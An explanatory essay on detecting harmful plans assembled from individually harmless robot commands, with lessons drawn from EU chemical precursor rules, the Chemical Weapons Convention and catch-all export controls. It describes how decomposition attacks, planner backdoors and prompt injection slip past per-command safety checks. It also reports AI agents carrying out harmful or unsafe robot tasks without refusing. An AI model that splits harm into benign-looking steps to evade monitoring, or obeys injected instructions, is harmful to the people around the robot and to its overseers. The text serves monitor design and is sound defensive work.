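# Detecting harmful plans assembled from individually benign robot commands

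## How harmless commands add up to harm

A robot that takes commands in ordinary language can do harm by following a series of commands that are each harmless alone. A safety check that examines one command at a time will not flag any of them. Governments have faced a similar problem in trade for decades. A buyer can assemble a weapon or a drug laboratory from goods that ordinary businesses buy every day, so governments use chemical and export rules to try to catch dangerous combinations without stopping ordinary trade.

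Suppose a household robot pours cleaning fluid into a cup, carries the cup to a table and later serves coffee in it. Altaweel, Al Nahian and colleagues (2026), in *PROTEA*, their study of language models as judges of robot plans, use a case like this to show how unrelated chores can hide an attack. An afternoon's work might look like this, where a command is one instruction to the robot and a plan is an ordered series of commands meant to reach a goal:

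| Command | By itself | The cup afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Pour some cleaning fluid into the cup | Measuring out a cleaner | Holds cleaning fluid |
| Wipe the sink | A chore | No change |
| Put the cup on the table | Tidying up | Holds cleaning fluid, stands where people drink |
| Water the plants | A chore | No change |
| Take out the rubbish | A chore | No change |
| Serve coffee in the cup on the table | Serving a drink | Someone drinks from it |

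A per-command filter checks each command without regard to the others, and it passes all six. The danger comes from what is in the cup, which the last command does not specify. Making the filter stricter does not help much. People do measure out cleaner in cups, so blocking the pouring would interfere with ordinary cleaning, and blocking the last command would stop the robot from serving coffee.

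A camera helps with some cases of this kind. Sun and Zhang (2026), in *When Coding Agents Get Arms*, point out that turning on an induction cooker is routine unless the pot on it is empty, which a robot can check by looking. The cup is harder to check because a little clear fluid at the bottom looks like water, and the reliable evidence is a record that the robot itself poured it there. A sequence-level monitor uses such evidence to judge commands together, in order, with their effects on the world. If it also keeps a memory across steps, sessions or users, it is a stateful monitor. The trace is the record the monitor works from, containing the history of commands, observations and results.

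### From an instruction to a change in the world

A robot carries out a general instruction such as "wash dishes" in several stages. First, a program called a planner, which may be a classical search program or a language model, turns the instruction into a list of steps. The prompts in *CAPSafe* (2026), a safety benchmark for household robots, require a language model to build this list from a fixed menu of permitted steps. In its plan, the robot may carry only one object at a time and must open a closed container before taking anything out of it.

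Another program turns each step into movement. In Google DeepMind's (2025) system, the planner sends each step as a natural-language instruction to a vision-language-action model, which converts camera images and words into motor control. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) describes a newer planner that also tracks progress through continuous video, so that the robot can retry a failed step. Each movement changes the robot's surroundings, and the next step starts from that new state.

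A check can sit at any of these stages, and what it can catch depends on the stage:

- On the user's instruction, it has the stated purpose but nothing about what is in the cup.
- On the finished plan, before the robot moves, it has every step in view, provided that all the steps belong to one plan.
- Between the planner and the action model, it can stop a single step. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, describes a benchmark that measures, among other things, whether the planner refuses unsafe calls at this point.
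- At the motors, it can limit force and speed or stop the robot when a person comes too close. Serving coffee gently passes every such test.
- On stored traces, perhaps on a server that collects them from many robots, it can connect events that lie days apart.

Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From bits to atoms*, divide robots into four layers for the same purpose: the physical parts, the operating software, the decision algorithms, and the cloud services and data behind them. They warn that a harmlessly worded instruction can still lead to hazardous action, and they want proposed plans checked for meaning as well as against physical constraints. The coffee cup example breaks no physical constraint, because the arm can reach the cup, the grip holds and nothing collides. Detecting the harm therefore depends on whatever part of the system tracks meaning and history.

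Harm is sometimes easier to detect in the user's instruction than in the individual robot commands. Sun and Zhang openly asked an AI agent with a real robot arm to draw a Nazi flag on a whiteboard. The agent broke the picture into strokes, worked out the coordinates and drew them. A check on the instruction could have stopped the drawing before it began, but a check that received one stroke at a time would have had only lines to evaluate.

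In late 2026, several kinds of robot accept open-ended commands. Parada reports that Apptronik's humanoid Apollo 2, told to put a watering can into a green bin on the bottom shelf, walked to the table, picked up the can, carried it to the bin and placed it inside. Hansen and Xu show Boston Dynamics' four-legged Spot fetching popcorn in response to a conversational request, using a planner now available to any developer. A successor to the action model followed in November. In *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, Parada (2026) calls it the company's most capable. Sun and Zhang's experiments show that general-purpose coding agents can also control a robot arm without training for the task.

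Humanoid robots are further behind in homes. *Can a humanoid robot clean your house?* (Frandino, 2026) describes a San Francisco company betting on humanoids for a cleaning service. But start-ups are only beginning to test such machines in homes, and experts expect wider adoption to take years, according to CBS News' *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen*.

### A formal definition

Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, define the problem for AI agents that work in software. A user with a harmful goal *h* splits it into *k* requests, *q*₁ to *q*ₖ, such that

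*q*₁ ∪ *q*₂ ∪ … ∪ *q*ₖ ⊨ *h*, and

*q*ᵢ ⊭ *h* for every *i* from 1 to *k*.

Here ⊨ means "is enough to achieve" and ⊭ means "is not enough to achieve". The requests achieve *h* together, but none does so alone. Pramod and colleagues call this a decomposition attack. In their benchmark, *k* ranges from three to thirteen, with a median of seven. For the coffee cup, *k* is three.

For a robot, the definition must also include the order of the commands and the state of the surroundings. The same three commands do no harm if the robot serves the coffee first and pours the cleaning fluid into the empty cup afterwards, because nobody drinks the fluid. They also do no harm if the robot pours the fluid first but washes the cup before adding the coffee. Sun and Zhang write *s*ₜ for the state of the world after *t* steps and *U* for the set of unsafe states. An action *a*ₜ takes the world to the next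 state *s*ₜ₊₁ = *T*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ), and a run is unsafe if it enters *U* at any step.

Whether a command is harmless alone depends on the state in which the robot carries it out. Serving coffee is harmless if the cup is clean but harmful if it holds cleaning fluid. Each command is therefore tested from an ordinary state *s*₀. The commands *q*₁ to *q*ₖ are harmless alone but harmful together if *T*(*s*₀, *q*ᵢ), the state after carrying out only *q*ᵢ, is outside the set of harmful states *U* for every *i*, while carrying out all of them in order from *s*₀ leads into *U*. This definition covers accidents as well as attacks because it doesn't depend on anyone's goal.

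Ordinary chores separate the steps of a harmful plan, so a monitor has to search for those steps among the other commands. A log of 30 commands contains 4,060 different sets of three, and a log of 300 contains about 4.5 million. Parada says the current Gemini planner's tasks take several minutes and involve hundreds of decisions, so a log of 300 is plausible. A monitor that tracks the cup avoids most of this search because few commands involve the cup, but it has to pick the right object to track before anything looks wrong.

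### Who is behind the plan, and how far it stretches

A user may hide a purpose, and give the three commands at intervals in order to poison a guest.

An attacker may also compromise the planner of an innocent user. The attacker can plant a backdoor, which makes the model produce harmful steps when a hidden trigger appears. Or they can use prompt injection, placing text in an email or web page that the planner follows as though the user had written it. For example, the user might ask for a tidy kitchen and a coffee, and the attacker could make the planner add cleaning fluid to the coffee.

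Commands can also add up to harm when nobody intends it. One person has the robot put some cleaner in a cup to treat a stain and forgets about it. Another later asks for coffee, and the planner picks the nearest cup, which still has the cleaner in it.

Sun and Zhang tested robot control under all three conditions, using 36 tasks and three OpenAI models, one of them at three levels of reasoning effort. The runs ended in an unsafe state in 71 to 100% of cases where the user was unaware of the danger, 50 to 100% where the user was malicious, and 82 to 91% where a third party had injected instructions. No model refused a task or asked for confirmation. With so few tasks in each group, the differences between the groups mean little. The lack of refusals matters more, especially because each run began from a single instruction. Models that carry out an openly harmful instruction are unlikely to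 object when the harm is spread across commands given over an afternoon.

A monitor that tracks only the robot's movements cannot tell these cases apart, because the movements are the same. Feng and colleagues make the similar point that an attacker's laser pulse and an unlucky reflection can cause the same sensor failure, in which an obstacle goes undetected, and the same collision.

With a fuller trace that contains both the user's words and the planner's steps, a monitor can compare them and distinguish some of the cases. If the user asked only for coffee and a step pours cleaning fluid, that step came from the planner or from something the planner read. Unless the trace also contains the injected text, it's often impossible to tell from one trace whether an attacker planted the step or the planner reasoned badly. A monitor also can't distinguish a poisoner from a forgetful householder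 by their behaviour if both give the same commands. The robot should withhold the coffee in every case, but the cause or motive matters for what people do next, such as repairing the planner, warning the householder or calling the police.

Harmful plans also differ in how many sessions they span. If all the steps are in one plan, a single check before the robot starts can examine them together. The steps may instead be spread over many sessions, with a command involving cleaning fluid on Monday and one involving coffee on Thursday. One session can also affect all later ones. In a case from Sun and Zhang, an email induces the agent to cut the permitted rotation of a robot's joint from 320 to 40 degrees in a settings file, and every later task runs under the false limit.

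The steps may also be spread across many users or robots. Parada describes different types of robot working as a team. In such a team, one robot could fill the cup and another could serve from it, and neither robot's record would show anything harmful.

It is much easier to establish which times, accounts and robots a plan involves than why someone made it. A monitor can do so if it stores the time, account name and robot identifier for each command and can combine these records across machines. The records do not show whether two people who each gave half of the commands were acting together.

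### Measuring a monitor

Four measures describe how well a monitor does. The base rate is the share of all cases that are harmful before any check. Recall is the share of harmful cases that the monitor flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it wrongly flags. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are really harmful. With invented numbers:

1. Plans checked: 10,000
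2. Harmful plans among them: 100, a base rate of 1%
3. Harmless plans: 9,900
4. Harmful plans flagged: 90
5. Harmful plans missed: 10
6. Recall: 90 ÷ 100 = 90%
7. Harmless plans flagged: 495
8. False-positive rate: 495 ÷ 9,900 = 5%
9. All plans flagged: 90 + 495 = 585
10. Precision: 90 ÷ 585 = about 15%

So most of a monitor's alarms can be false even if it catches nine in ten harmful plans. Precision depends on the base rate as well as on the monitor. If half of the 10,000 plans had been harmful, the same recall and false-positive rate would have given a precision of 95%. Harmful plans are often that common in test collections, but not in homes. Pramod and colleagues note that misuse is rare in the world but common in benchmarks, so they report recall at a false-positive rate of at most 10%. Recall doesn't measure whether a flag came in time, however, so a flag raised after the guest has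 drunk the coffee still counts as a success.

Their results also show how much a monitor of software agents misses when it judges one step at a time. With the same language model as judge, a monitor that received only the agent's current message caught 78% of the harmful decompositions, while one that rated the same actions with the whole preceding conversation caught 94%. The single-message monitor did far better than the formal definition would suggest, probably because real decompositions seldom fit that definition exactly. In many of the traces, the agent did something concretely harmful several requests before the final one, such as drafting an email to steal passwords. A robot command like "Put the cup on the table" reveals much less, so the gap between the two kinds of monitor may well be wider for robots.

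## How chemical precursor rules pick out dangerous purchases

A precursor is a chemical with ordinary uses that someone can also turn into a drug, an explosive or a chemical weapon. Buying one, like commanding a robot to pour cleaning fluid into a cup, usually looks harmless because it usually is. Shampoo, carpet cleaner and printer ink can all contain low concentrations of explosives precursors, according to the European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2018), written before the EU tightened its rules on them. Governments look at the substance, its strength, the amount, the buyer and the stated purpose instead of banning such chemicals. They weigh each factor differently depending on the harm they fear.

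### Lists, limits and licences

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1148* (2019) sorts explosives precursors into two lists. Anyone may buy a substance on the first list up to a set concentration. Above that limit, members of the public may not buy it, bring it into the country, possess it or use it, but businesses that need it for their trade may. Substances on the second list have no limit, but sellers must report suspicious purchases of them. Sellers must also report suspicious purchases of substances on the first list at any concentration, except in complex mixtures that contain only traces.

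Lawmakers decide how to treat a substance by considering the threat it poses, how much of it is traded, and whether a weaker version would still do its ordinary job but be much less useful for making explosives. If such a version exists, shops can sell it without asking buyers what they intend to do with it. A cap on the force of a robot's arm works similarly. Neither limit helps when the lawful and harmful uses need the same thing, as with the cleaning fluid in the cup.

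For some restricted substances, a member state may license members of the public to buy concentrations up to a second, higher limit. Officials must consider whether the applicant needs the substance, whether a weaker product or an alternative would do, how the substance will be stored, and whether the applicant has a criminal record. They must refuse if they have reasonable grounds to doubt that the purpose is legitimate. A licence lasts up to three years. For four substances, lawmakers found no legitimate public use above the limit and ended licensing.

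The seller then checks the buyer. At each sale to a licence holder, the seller checks the licence and proof of identity and writes the amount sold on the licence. A business customer must prove its representative's identity and state its trade and the intended use, and the seller must judge whether that use fits the trade. The European Commission's *Guidelines for the implementation of Regulation (EU) 2019/1148* (2020) warn sellers about students who claim to buy for a university. Such a student may know the university's address, its tax number and what the product is for, but have no authority to buy it.

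Sellers do not have to repeat the questions for a business they have checked within the past year, unless the new purchase differs significantly from earlier ones. Examples in the guidelines include a much larger order without a logical explanation, or a change of address, delivery method or means of payment. Sellers therefore use their own records to judge what is normal for each customer. Similarly, a robot monitor with a memory could learn a household's habits and ask questions only when a command departs from them. But matching those habits is weak evidence of safety if the harmful plan uses only familiar commands, as the plan with the coffee cup does.

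Sellers keep their records for 18 months, because a buyer may wait a long time before making an explosive.

### What makes a purchase suspicious

Article 9 of the regulation lists five kinds of behaviour that should prompt a report. The customer:

- seems unclear about the intended use;
- seems unfamiliar with that use or cannot explain it plausibly;
- wants to buy "in quantities, combinations or concentrations uncommon for legitimate use";
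- will not prove their identity, their address or, where it matters, their status as a business;
- insists on an unusual way of paying, such as a large amount of cash.

Only the third sign concerns the goods, and its word "combinations" is the only part of the list under which a seller judges substances together. The other signs depend on a conversation or a payment, and a robot that takes commands all day has fewer of those to judge by. It could ask why its user wants something, but it has little reason to if the user gives only ordinary commands.

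The legal test is whether, taking all relevant factors into account, there are reasonable grounds to suspect that the buyer intends to make explosives illegally. Under the guidelines, a single warning sign should make a seller more attentive, but it is enough to require a report only in some cases. Because there is no score or fixed threshold, sellers can consider circumstances that legislators did not foresee, but they may also judge the same purchase differently, and nobody can work out the false-positive rate in advance. The Commission publishes only some of the warning signs and reserves the rest for an expert committee, so most sellers work from the shorter list.

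A seller may refuse or complete a suspicious sale, but either way must report it within 24 hours to a national contact point, which is open day and night. The 24 hours start when the seller considers the transaction suspicious, which may be long after the purchase. The Commission recommends that sellers also review past sales, perhaps weekly or monthly. A seller who finds a suspicious four-week-old purchase in a monthly review can report it the next day and still meet the deadline, but the buyer has had a month to use the chemicals. A monitor for robots needs a deadline that starts at the event itself, because a robot can serve coffee minutes after pouring cleaning fluid into it.

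The guidelines suggest automated searches for combinations of substances, and for several small purchases by one customer, that together might be suspicious. They also call for trained people to review the results and for authorities to give sellers regular feedback on their reports. Sellers need that feedback to learn which reports were right and adjust the search.

The law also deals with unlisted substances, but one at a time. A member state that has reasonable grounds to believe a substance could be used for explosives may restrict it, or require reports on it, without waiting for the rest of the Union. The Commission can then, within 60 days, find the measure unjustified and require the state to change or withdraw it.

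### Drug precursors and substances on no list

The rules for drug precursors are older and focus on the businesses that make and trade the chemicals. A 1988 United Nations convention requires countries to prevent diversion, the movement of chemicals from legal trade into illegal drug production. The EU does this through Regulation 273/2004 for trade within the EU and Regulation 111/2005 for trade with other countries.

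The European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2025) explains how these regulations sort listed substances into categories. Category 1 contains chemicals that supply the core molecule of a drug and are essential to making it. Category 2 contains less sensitive substances. Category 3 contains bulk chemicals that illegal laboratories need but that industry also uses widely. A fourth category covers certain medicines and applies only to external trade. Depending on the category, a business may need a licence or registration, secure premises, a named responsible officer and three years of transaction records. It may also have to sell only to customers who are themselves licensed or registered, so that each seller checks the next buyer.

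Customers must also declare what they will use the chemical for. For trade inside the EU, the declaration is a stamped and signed document on headed notepaper. People interviewed by the Commission's researchers called it inefficient, prone to error and easy to falsify. About 3,500 businesses check these declarations but lack adequate means to verify them.

How well the system works depends on the kind of chemical. The European Commission's *Evaluation of the EU drug precursors regulations* (2020) concluded that controls had largely stopped the diversion of the core chemicals for synthetic drugs, although drug makers had by then switched to substitutes designed to avoid the lists. It found that prevention had not been effective for bulk chemicals. Illegal laboratories need only a small fraction of what lawful industry produces, so a few careless or corrupt sellers can supply them even if all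 the others obey the law.

One chemical used to make heroin is also produced and traded lawfully, and heroin makers need only about 0.01% of that lawful amount. If purchases divided in the same proportion, a check that caught every criminal purchase and wrongly flagged only 1% of lawful ones would flag about 100 lawful purchases for every criminal one.

Adding a substance to a list also takes 12 to 15 months, according to the evaluation. The European Union Drugs Agency (EUDA, 2026) announced in April 2026 that the Commission was bringing nine more chemicals under control after the agency's 2025 assessments. The controls applied from 18 September.

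The EU has two ways of dealing with a substance that is not yet on its list of controlled chemicals. One is a voluntary monitoring list of such substances that often turn up in drug production. Authorities give the monitoring list only to businesses they trust and ask them to report suspicious orders. Keeping it secret makes it harder for criminals to learn which chemicals the authorities are watching, but a company outside the trusted group may sell one of those chemicals without knowing it is a concern.

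The other is a catch-all clause, which controls an unlisted item because of its suspected use or user. It lets member states empower their authorities to demand information about orders, enter business premises and, inside the Union, detain and seize consignments. For unlisted substances, each state decides whether to adopt these powers, and the European Commission reports that only a few have. Authorities that have the powers find it hard to gather enough evidence to justify using them, because the substance itself is legal. At the external border, they can stop an import or export but cannot seize the goods under the regulation, which weakens the deterrent.

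A catch-all rule works only if somebody is obliged to apply it, knows what evidence is enough, and can act usefully on that evidence. A robot's general instruction not to help with harm could fail for the same reasons if no part of the system has the job of checking for combinations of commands or the power to stop the next step.

In December 2025 the Commission proposed to replace the two drug regulations with one. *Proposed EU regulation on drug precursors* (Bąkowski, 2026), a briefing for members of the European Parliament, explains that listing individual substances had run into difficulty as drug markets changed. The new law would introduce special rules for the substitutes and replace much of the paperwork with a central electronic system. The expected saving is €25.27 million a year, according to the European Parliament's *Monitoring and controlling drug precursors*.

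The proposal is not yet law. The European Economic and Social Committee (2026), an advisory body, adopted its opinion on 29 April by 195 votes with one abstention. In early November two committees of the Parliament backed the draft by 85 votes to four, with six abstentions (The Brussels Times, *EU pushes tougher chemical rules to combat drug precursors in online trade*, 2026). Their version would require reports of suspicious transactions in unlisted precursors. Online marketplaces would have to verify a seller's authorisation before a listing goes live. Talks on the final text can start only once the Council, which represents the national governments, has agreed its position.

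### Defining a weapon by its purpose

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, defines chemical weapons by purpose instead of by a list. Under Article II, every toxic chemical and precursor is a chemical weapon unless its holder intends it for a purpose the treaty permits and "the types and quantities" are "consistent with such purposes". Lawyers call this the general purpose criterion. The permitted purposes include industry, agriculture, medicine, research, law enforcement and protection against chemical weapons.

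The treaty's condition on types and quantities means that a laboratory cannot justify keeping a toxic chemical just by naming a permitted purpose. Testing gas masks is a permitted purpose, for example, and a few grams would be consistent with it, but several tonnes would not. The condition lets inspectors test a laboratory's intentions, which they cannot observe, by measuring how much of the chemical it holds.

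The criterion can apply to any chemical, listed or not, including chemicals nobody has invented yet. Chlorine is on none of the treaty's lists, because waterworks and factories use it in huge amounts, but it becomes a chemical weapon as soon as someone intends to gas people with it. Article II covers chemicals, munitions and specialised equipment "together or separately", so a precursor can count as a weapon while it is still in its drum, before anyone has put the parts together. By the same logic, a user who means to poison a guest breaks the rule with the first command, when the robot pours the cleaning fluid.

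The criterion is hard to apply because inspectors cannot look for intentions across a whole chemical industry. The treaty therefore also has three lists of chemicals, called schedules, and sets amounts above which states must declare industrial activity. For example, they must declare any site that made more than 30 tonnes of a chemical on the third schedule in the previous year. The schedules direct inspectors to particular plants without narrowing the definition of a weapon. Designers of a robot monitor could similarly forbid any plan that leads to harm, while focusing the monitor mainly on a short list of objects and actions, such as cleaning products and anything people eat or drink from.

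The first half of the criterion depends on what someone intends, so it would miss the forgetful householder. A robot's rule must cover foreseeable results as well as purposes. The second half is easier to apply to robots. Carrying a cup of cleaner to the table where people drink does not fit the purpose of cleaning, and a monitor can detect this without knowing anyone's intent.

### What the rules cost and what they catch

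Almost everyone whom these rules affect is innocent. Businesses in the EU lawfully use about 10.6 million tonnes of drug precursors a year, according to the European Commission's 2025 assessment. About 4,000 licences or registrations were active in 2023, and small and medium-sized companies make up an estimated 92% of the businesses that hold them. The assessment estimates what the main duties cost each year:

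| Duty | Cost to businesses (€ million a year) | Cost to authorities (€ million a year) |
|---|---|---|
| Customer declarations | 22.50 | No figure |
| Import and export authorisations | 6.41 | 6.87 |
| Annual reports | 3.21 | 3.21 |
| Renewing licences and registrations | 0.22 | 0.71 |

Customer declarations account for about 70% of the yearly cost to businesses, or some €6,400 for each of the 3,500 businesses that check them. Licences are cheap by comparison, because an official examines a business once and the result holds for years, whereas staff have to collect and check declarations from one customer after another. Declarations are also the duty that interviewees found easy to cheat. A robot that asked its user to explain every command would have the same defect, because it would irritate honest people many times a day and stop only those who had not prepared an answer.

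In a survey for the 2020 evaluation, 29 of 81 companies thought the rules imposed unnecessary burdens, and another 29 found them acceptable. The benefits are harder to measure. The European Commission admitted in that evaluation that no rigorous method exists for putting a money value on the drugs that nobody made because the chemicals were missing. It still concluded that the efficiency of the rules was "not in doubt", based largely on the opinions of those it consulted. In its 2025 assessment, the Commission was more cautious, saying that measures against illegal trade work for a limited time, while the burden on legal trade is permanent.

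Reports of suspicious transactions are few and unevenly spread, so they provide less firm evidence than they should. In 2023, authorities in 16 member states received 324 reports about drug precursors. Three of those states received roughly two thirds of the total, and seven states reported none. The European Commission compares this with 1,900 cases that year in which authorities seized traditional precursors diverted from legal trade.

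Even if every report had concerned a different one of those cases, sellers would have flagged only 17% of them. The real share could be well below that, since some reports must have been about innocent customers and the seizures don't include undiscovered diversions. But the comparison may also be unfair to sellers, because some member states did not answer the survey that counted the reports, and a report that stops a sale early may make a seizure unnecessary.

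The figures do not show how many of the 324 reports led to a seizure, an arrest or nothing at all, so the system's precision cannot be calculated and its recall can only be guessed at. The Commission is even more guarded about explosives, and its 2018 assessment withholds details of incidents and attacks involving precursors because they could expose weaknesses in member states or endanger investigations. Designers of robot monitors can therefore learn a good deal about rules and procedures from decades of precursor controls, but there is very little data on how often the rules find the right person.

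The Commission suggests that sellers report so rarely partly because they do not know the rules or the common ways of making drugs. Both the voluntary list and the guidance on recognising suspicious orders go only to trusted businesses. Some sellers may also have nothing to report, because each order they receive looks ordinary.

### Who sees the combination

Suppose a buyer needs three chemicals and gets each from a different shop, in a normal amount and with a plausible reason. Article 9 tells sellers to watch for unusual combinations, but no seller in this case has a combination to look at. Each has one unremarkable sale. All three can follow the law perfectly and make no report. The rules do create several records that could bring the purchases together, though each has gaps:

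| Record | Who can read it | Purchases it brings together | When the combination becomes visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| A shop's own sales records | That shop | One customer's purchases at that shop | At the next sale, or in a weekly or monthly review |
| A buyer's licence | Every seller who checks it | Restricted explosives precursors bought under that licence, from any seller | At the next sale |
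| An online marketplace's data | The marketplace | Purchases from different sellers on the same site | As soon as its software or staff look |
| Reports to a national contact point | The authorities | Only purchases that some seller found suspicious | After the reports arrive |
| Annual reports on drug precursors | The authorities | Usually yearly totals for each business | Up to a year or more later |

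Each seller writes the amount sold on the buyer's licence, so the next seller can see earlier purchases. According to the European Commission's guidelines, this is partly to help sellers notice suspicious combinations of purchases. The system needs no central database, and sellers have the information before they hand over the goods. But it covers only members of the public, not businesses, and only in countries that issue licences. The licence records purchases of restricted substances, but not of weaker products or anything on the second list.

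For a robot, the nearest equivalent would be a record attached to the cup. If one robot recorded that it had filled the cup with cleaning fluid, a later robot could read the record and refuse to serve coffee in the cup, even if it had never seen the cup before. Like the licence, the record would be useful only if every robot wrote to it and nobody could swap the cup for an unmarked one.

National contact points have the widest view, but they receive reports only of purchases that sellers already find suspicious. If three purchases look innocent to three different shops, no shop reports them, so the contact point has nothing to combine. Lowering the threshold for reporting would bring in more of the ordinary purchases that matter, but also far more irrelevant ones. A robot company would have the same problem if each machine sent its log to a central server only after its own per-command filter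 raised an alarm.

The obvious remedy is to collect every sale in one place. The EU planned something similar for drug precursors, a function in its central database that would let businesses report online. It shelved the idea in about 2011 because of doubts that the benefits would justify the cost. The European Commission now estimates that adding the function would cost it about €430,000, far less than the €22.5 million businesses spend on declarations each year. Whether such a system would reveal combinations depends on whether it stored individual sales or only totals.

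Privacy is a stronger objection to a complete record of sales than cost. Nearly all of the information in it would be about people who have done nothing wrong, and EU law treats even the reporting of suspicious purchases as an interference with private life that needs justification. For the same reason, the explosives regulation requires online marketplaces to look for suspicious transactions but does not impose a general duty to monitor their users. By contrast, a company that runs its robots' planners on its own servers already receives the commands from every machine. It could search them for harmful combinations without waiting for a report, but it would then be keeping a detailed history of what its customers do at home.

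## How catch-all export rules reach goods on no list

Export controls, like precursor rules, begin with a list. It names dual-use items, which are goods, software and technology with both civil and military uses. The EU's list has more than 1,800 entries, according to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026). Weapon makers also need ordinary steel, pumps and electronics that are on no list, and some parts look much the same whether they are meant for a factory or a gun. Catch-all rules cover such goods based on their suspected use or user. A British case from 1990 shows how a list can fail without them.

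### The supergun

On 10 April 1990, customs officers at the English port of Teesport detained eight large steel tubes on their way to Iraq. They were labeled as oil pipes, but together they would have formed a gun barrel 180 feet long, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Found to Have Eased Way for Iraqi Supergun*. Gerald Bull, an artillery engineer who owned the Space Research Corporation (SRC) in Belgium, designed the gun.

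British law already required a licence for any military equipment, so the list covered the barrel, but only if an official recognised the tubes as parts of one. Officials had a chance to do so in 1988, according to a government statement in Hansard (1990), the record of the British Parliament. That June, a forge called Walter Somers asked the Department of Trade and Industry whether it needed a licence to send metal tubes to SRC. In July another manufacturer, Sheffield Forgemasters, asked about tubes that Iraq supposedly wanted for making polyethylene, and in August Walter Somers asked about that contract too. The department decided that none of the tubes needed a licence.

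Staff at Walter Somers were the first to notice something odd. SRC had not explained who the customer was or what the tubes were for, so Walter Somers reported the approach to defence intelligence. A Ministry of Defence scientist thought the tubes might be pressure vessels or gun barrels. Both details come from a Security Service note of July 1988, which The Independent's *'Unbelievable' project and the SIS failure* (1996) reprints from the report of Sir Richard Scott, the judge who investigated British exports to Iraq. The US Embassy, London's *US Ambassador (London) telegram to Secretary of State Baker (Iraqi supergun affair)* reports that Sir Hal Miller, the local member of Parliament, also said he had repeatedly told officials that the specifications did not match the stated use.

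Walter Somers was approached again, this time about aiming equipment. The department told the firm that it would not license such equipment, but did nothing more "in the absence of a connection between this and any other orders", as a minister said in a written answer of 13 December in Hansard (1990). The orders for gun parts also carried the number of a real petrochemical project, so anyone who checked whether the project existed would have been reassured.

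Scott found that nobody made the connection because the department had kept no written record at the time of what Miller and the firm told it, or of its own advice to the firm. Its licensing staff received each inquiry as a separate question about a tube, so they could not link the Walter Somers order to the Forgemasters order.

The intelligence services learned of the gun by another route. *Chance and friendship led to discovery of Iraqi supergun* (Blackhurst, 1995) reports that an arms dealer, Paul Grecian, told a police contact in September 1989 that Iraq was building an enormous artillery piece, and a month later named Bull as its coordinator. But a summary that reached ministers did not mention British companies. A minister said the government saw no clear connection between the gun and the British tubes until late March 1990 (Hansard, 1992).

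David James, chairman of Walter Somers' former parent company, told Scott's inquiry that he had helped make that connection. On a routine visit to the factory, he noticed a tube with a huge muzzle among the ordinary pipes and telephoned MI6, the foreign intelligence service. MI6 was already looking for parts of a bigger gun and asked for his help. He found through banking contacts that Sheffield Forgemasters was making those parts. This is James's own account, reported in Connett (1993), *Factory visit 'led to supergun discovery'*, but it fits the official dates. After the seizure, experts examined the tubes together with the firms' documents and confirmed that they belonged to a gun.

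So the connection depended on a tip about the project, the shape of one part, and information about who was making the others. The description of any single order contained none of this. By the time officials made the connection, parts had been leaving Britain for more than a year. The government said the gun could not be finished without the eight tubes at Teesport, so customs stopped the plan near its end.

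Official accounts disagree about how much the trade department knew. A written answer of 12 December in Hansard (1990) dates the department's first awareness of any military implications to April 1990. According to The Independent, Scott concluded that it had known of "possible military implications" in the Walter Somers order since June 1988. If Scott was right, the department lacked both the records to support a suspicion and a rule requiring it to act on one. When peers asked why SRC's name had not caused concern, a minister replied that the need for a licence "depends on the item and not necessarily on the end user". A per-command filter similarly checks each command without considering the plan it belongs to.

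### The three triggers in EU law

The EU's present rules are in Regulation 2021/821, which the Official Journal of the European Union (2021) sets out in full. Article 3 requires a licence, which the law calls an authorisation, to export any listed item. Article 4 is the catch-all. It applies to unlisted dual-use items that someone intends, entirely or in part, for one of these uses:

- chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, or missiles that can deliver them;
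- a military end use in a country under an arms embargo, for example as a component of military equipment or as a machine for making it;
- parts for military goods that somebody has already exported from an EU country illegally.

Article 4, like the general purpose criterion for chemical weapons, applies to goods based on their intended use. The exporter and the government may know different things about that use, so the article also specifies whose knowledge counts and what each must do with what they know.

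| Trigger | What the exporter has | What the exporter must do | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informed | Notice from the authority that the items are, or may be, for a prohibited use | Obtain a licence before exporting | Every member state |
| Aware | Knowledge that the items are for such a use | Notify the authority, which decides whether to require a licence | Every member state |
| Suspicion | Grounds for suspecting that the items are, or may be, for such a use | Obtain a licence before exporting | Only where national law says so |

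The first trigger is the easiest for an exporter to follow, because once the authority has told a firm that its steel tubes may be for a weapon, the firm no longer has to work out what they are for. In effect, the notice adds the tubes to the list for that firm. A robot company could do something similar by instructing one household's robot to hold any command involving a particular cup until a person approves it.

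Under the second trigger, the authority decides after the exporter has the information, and Article 4 sets no deadline for the decision. Article 4 does not expressly require exporters to investigate, so a firm that asks no questions may never become aware of anything. Article 5, a separate catch-all for surveillance technology, does refer to what an exporter learns from its "due diligence findings".

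The third trigger applies when an exporter has grounds for suspicion but no firm knowledge. It is stricter than the second in one way, because an exporter who suspects needs a licence, while one who knows must only notify the authority and wait for its decision. A robot's planner would rarely have conclusive evidence that a plan was harmful, so a rule that required such evidence would seldom stop a harmful plan. A record of cleaning fluid in a cup that the robot is about to fill with coffee could be enough for suspicion.

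Member states choose whether to adopt the suspicion trigger. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Information Note* (2026), a compilation of national measures from May, shows that 15 states apply it in full. Belgium applies it in part, in Flanders and Wallonia, and the other 11, including Germany and France, do not apply it. The number applying it in full has more than doubled from seven in the *Information Note* (2022). Some of that increase may come from better reporting, because the 2022 note lists Italy as not applying the trigger, but Italy now cites a decree in force since 2018.

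Article 4 might not have caught the supergun, because a catch-all covers only the harms its drafters choose. SRC's silence about the customer and the use would probably have given Walter Somers grounds for suspicion. But the military trigger requires an arms embargo imposed by the EU, the United Nations Security Council or the Organisation for Security and Co-operation in Europe. In 1988 Britain was applying its own guidelines against supplying lethal equipment to Iraq, and national guidelines do not count. The unlisted tubes might have passed again unless someone had suspected that the gun would fire chemical, biological or nuclear shells.

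### How the United States does it

The US Export Administration Regulations also contain end-use and end-user rules. The end-use rules require a licence for goods that would otherwise need none if the exporter knows they will go into, for example, a missile or a chemical weapon. The end-user rules apply to particular buyers, many of them named on the government's Entity List. A product that a firm can send to most customers without a licence may need one if the buyer is on that list.

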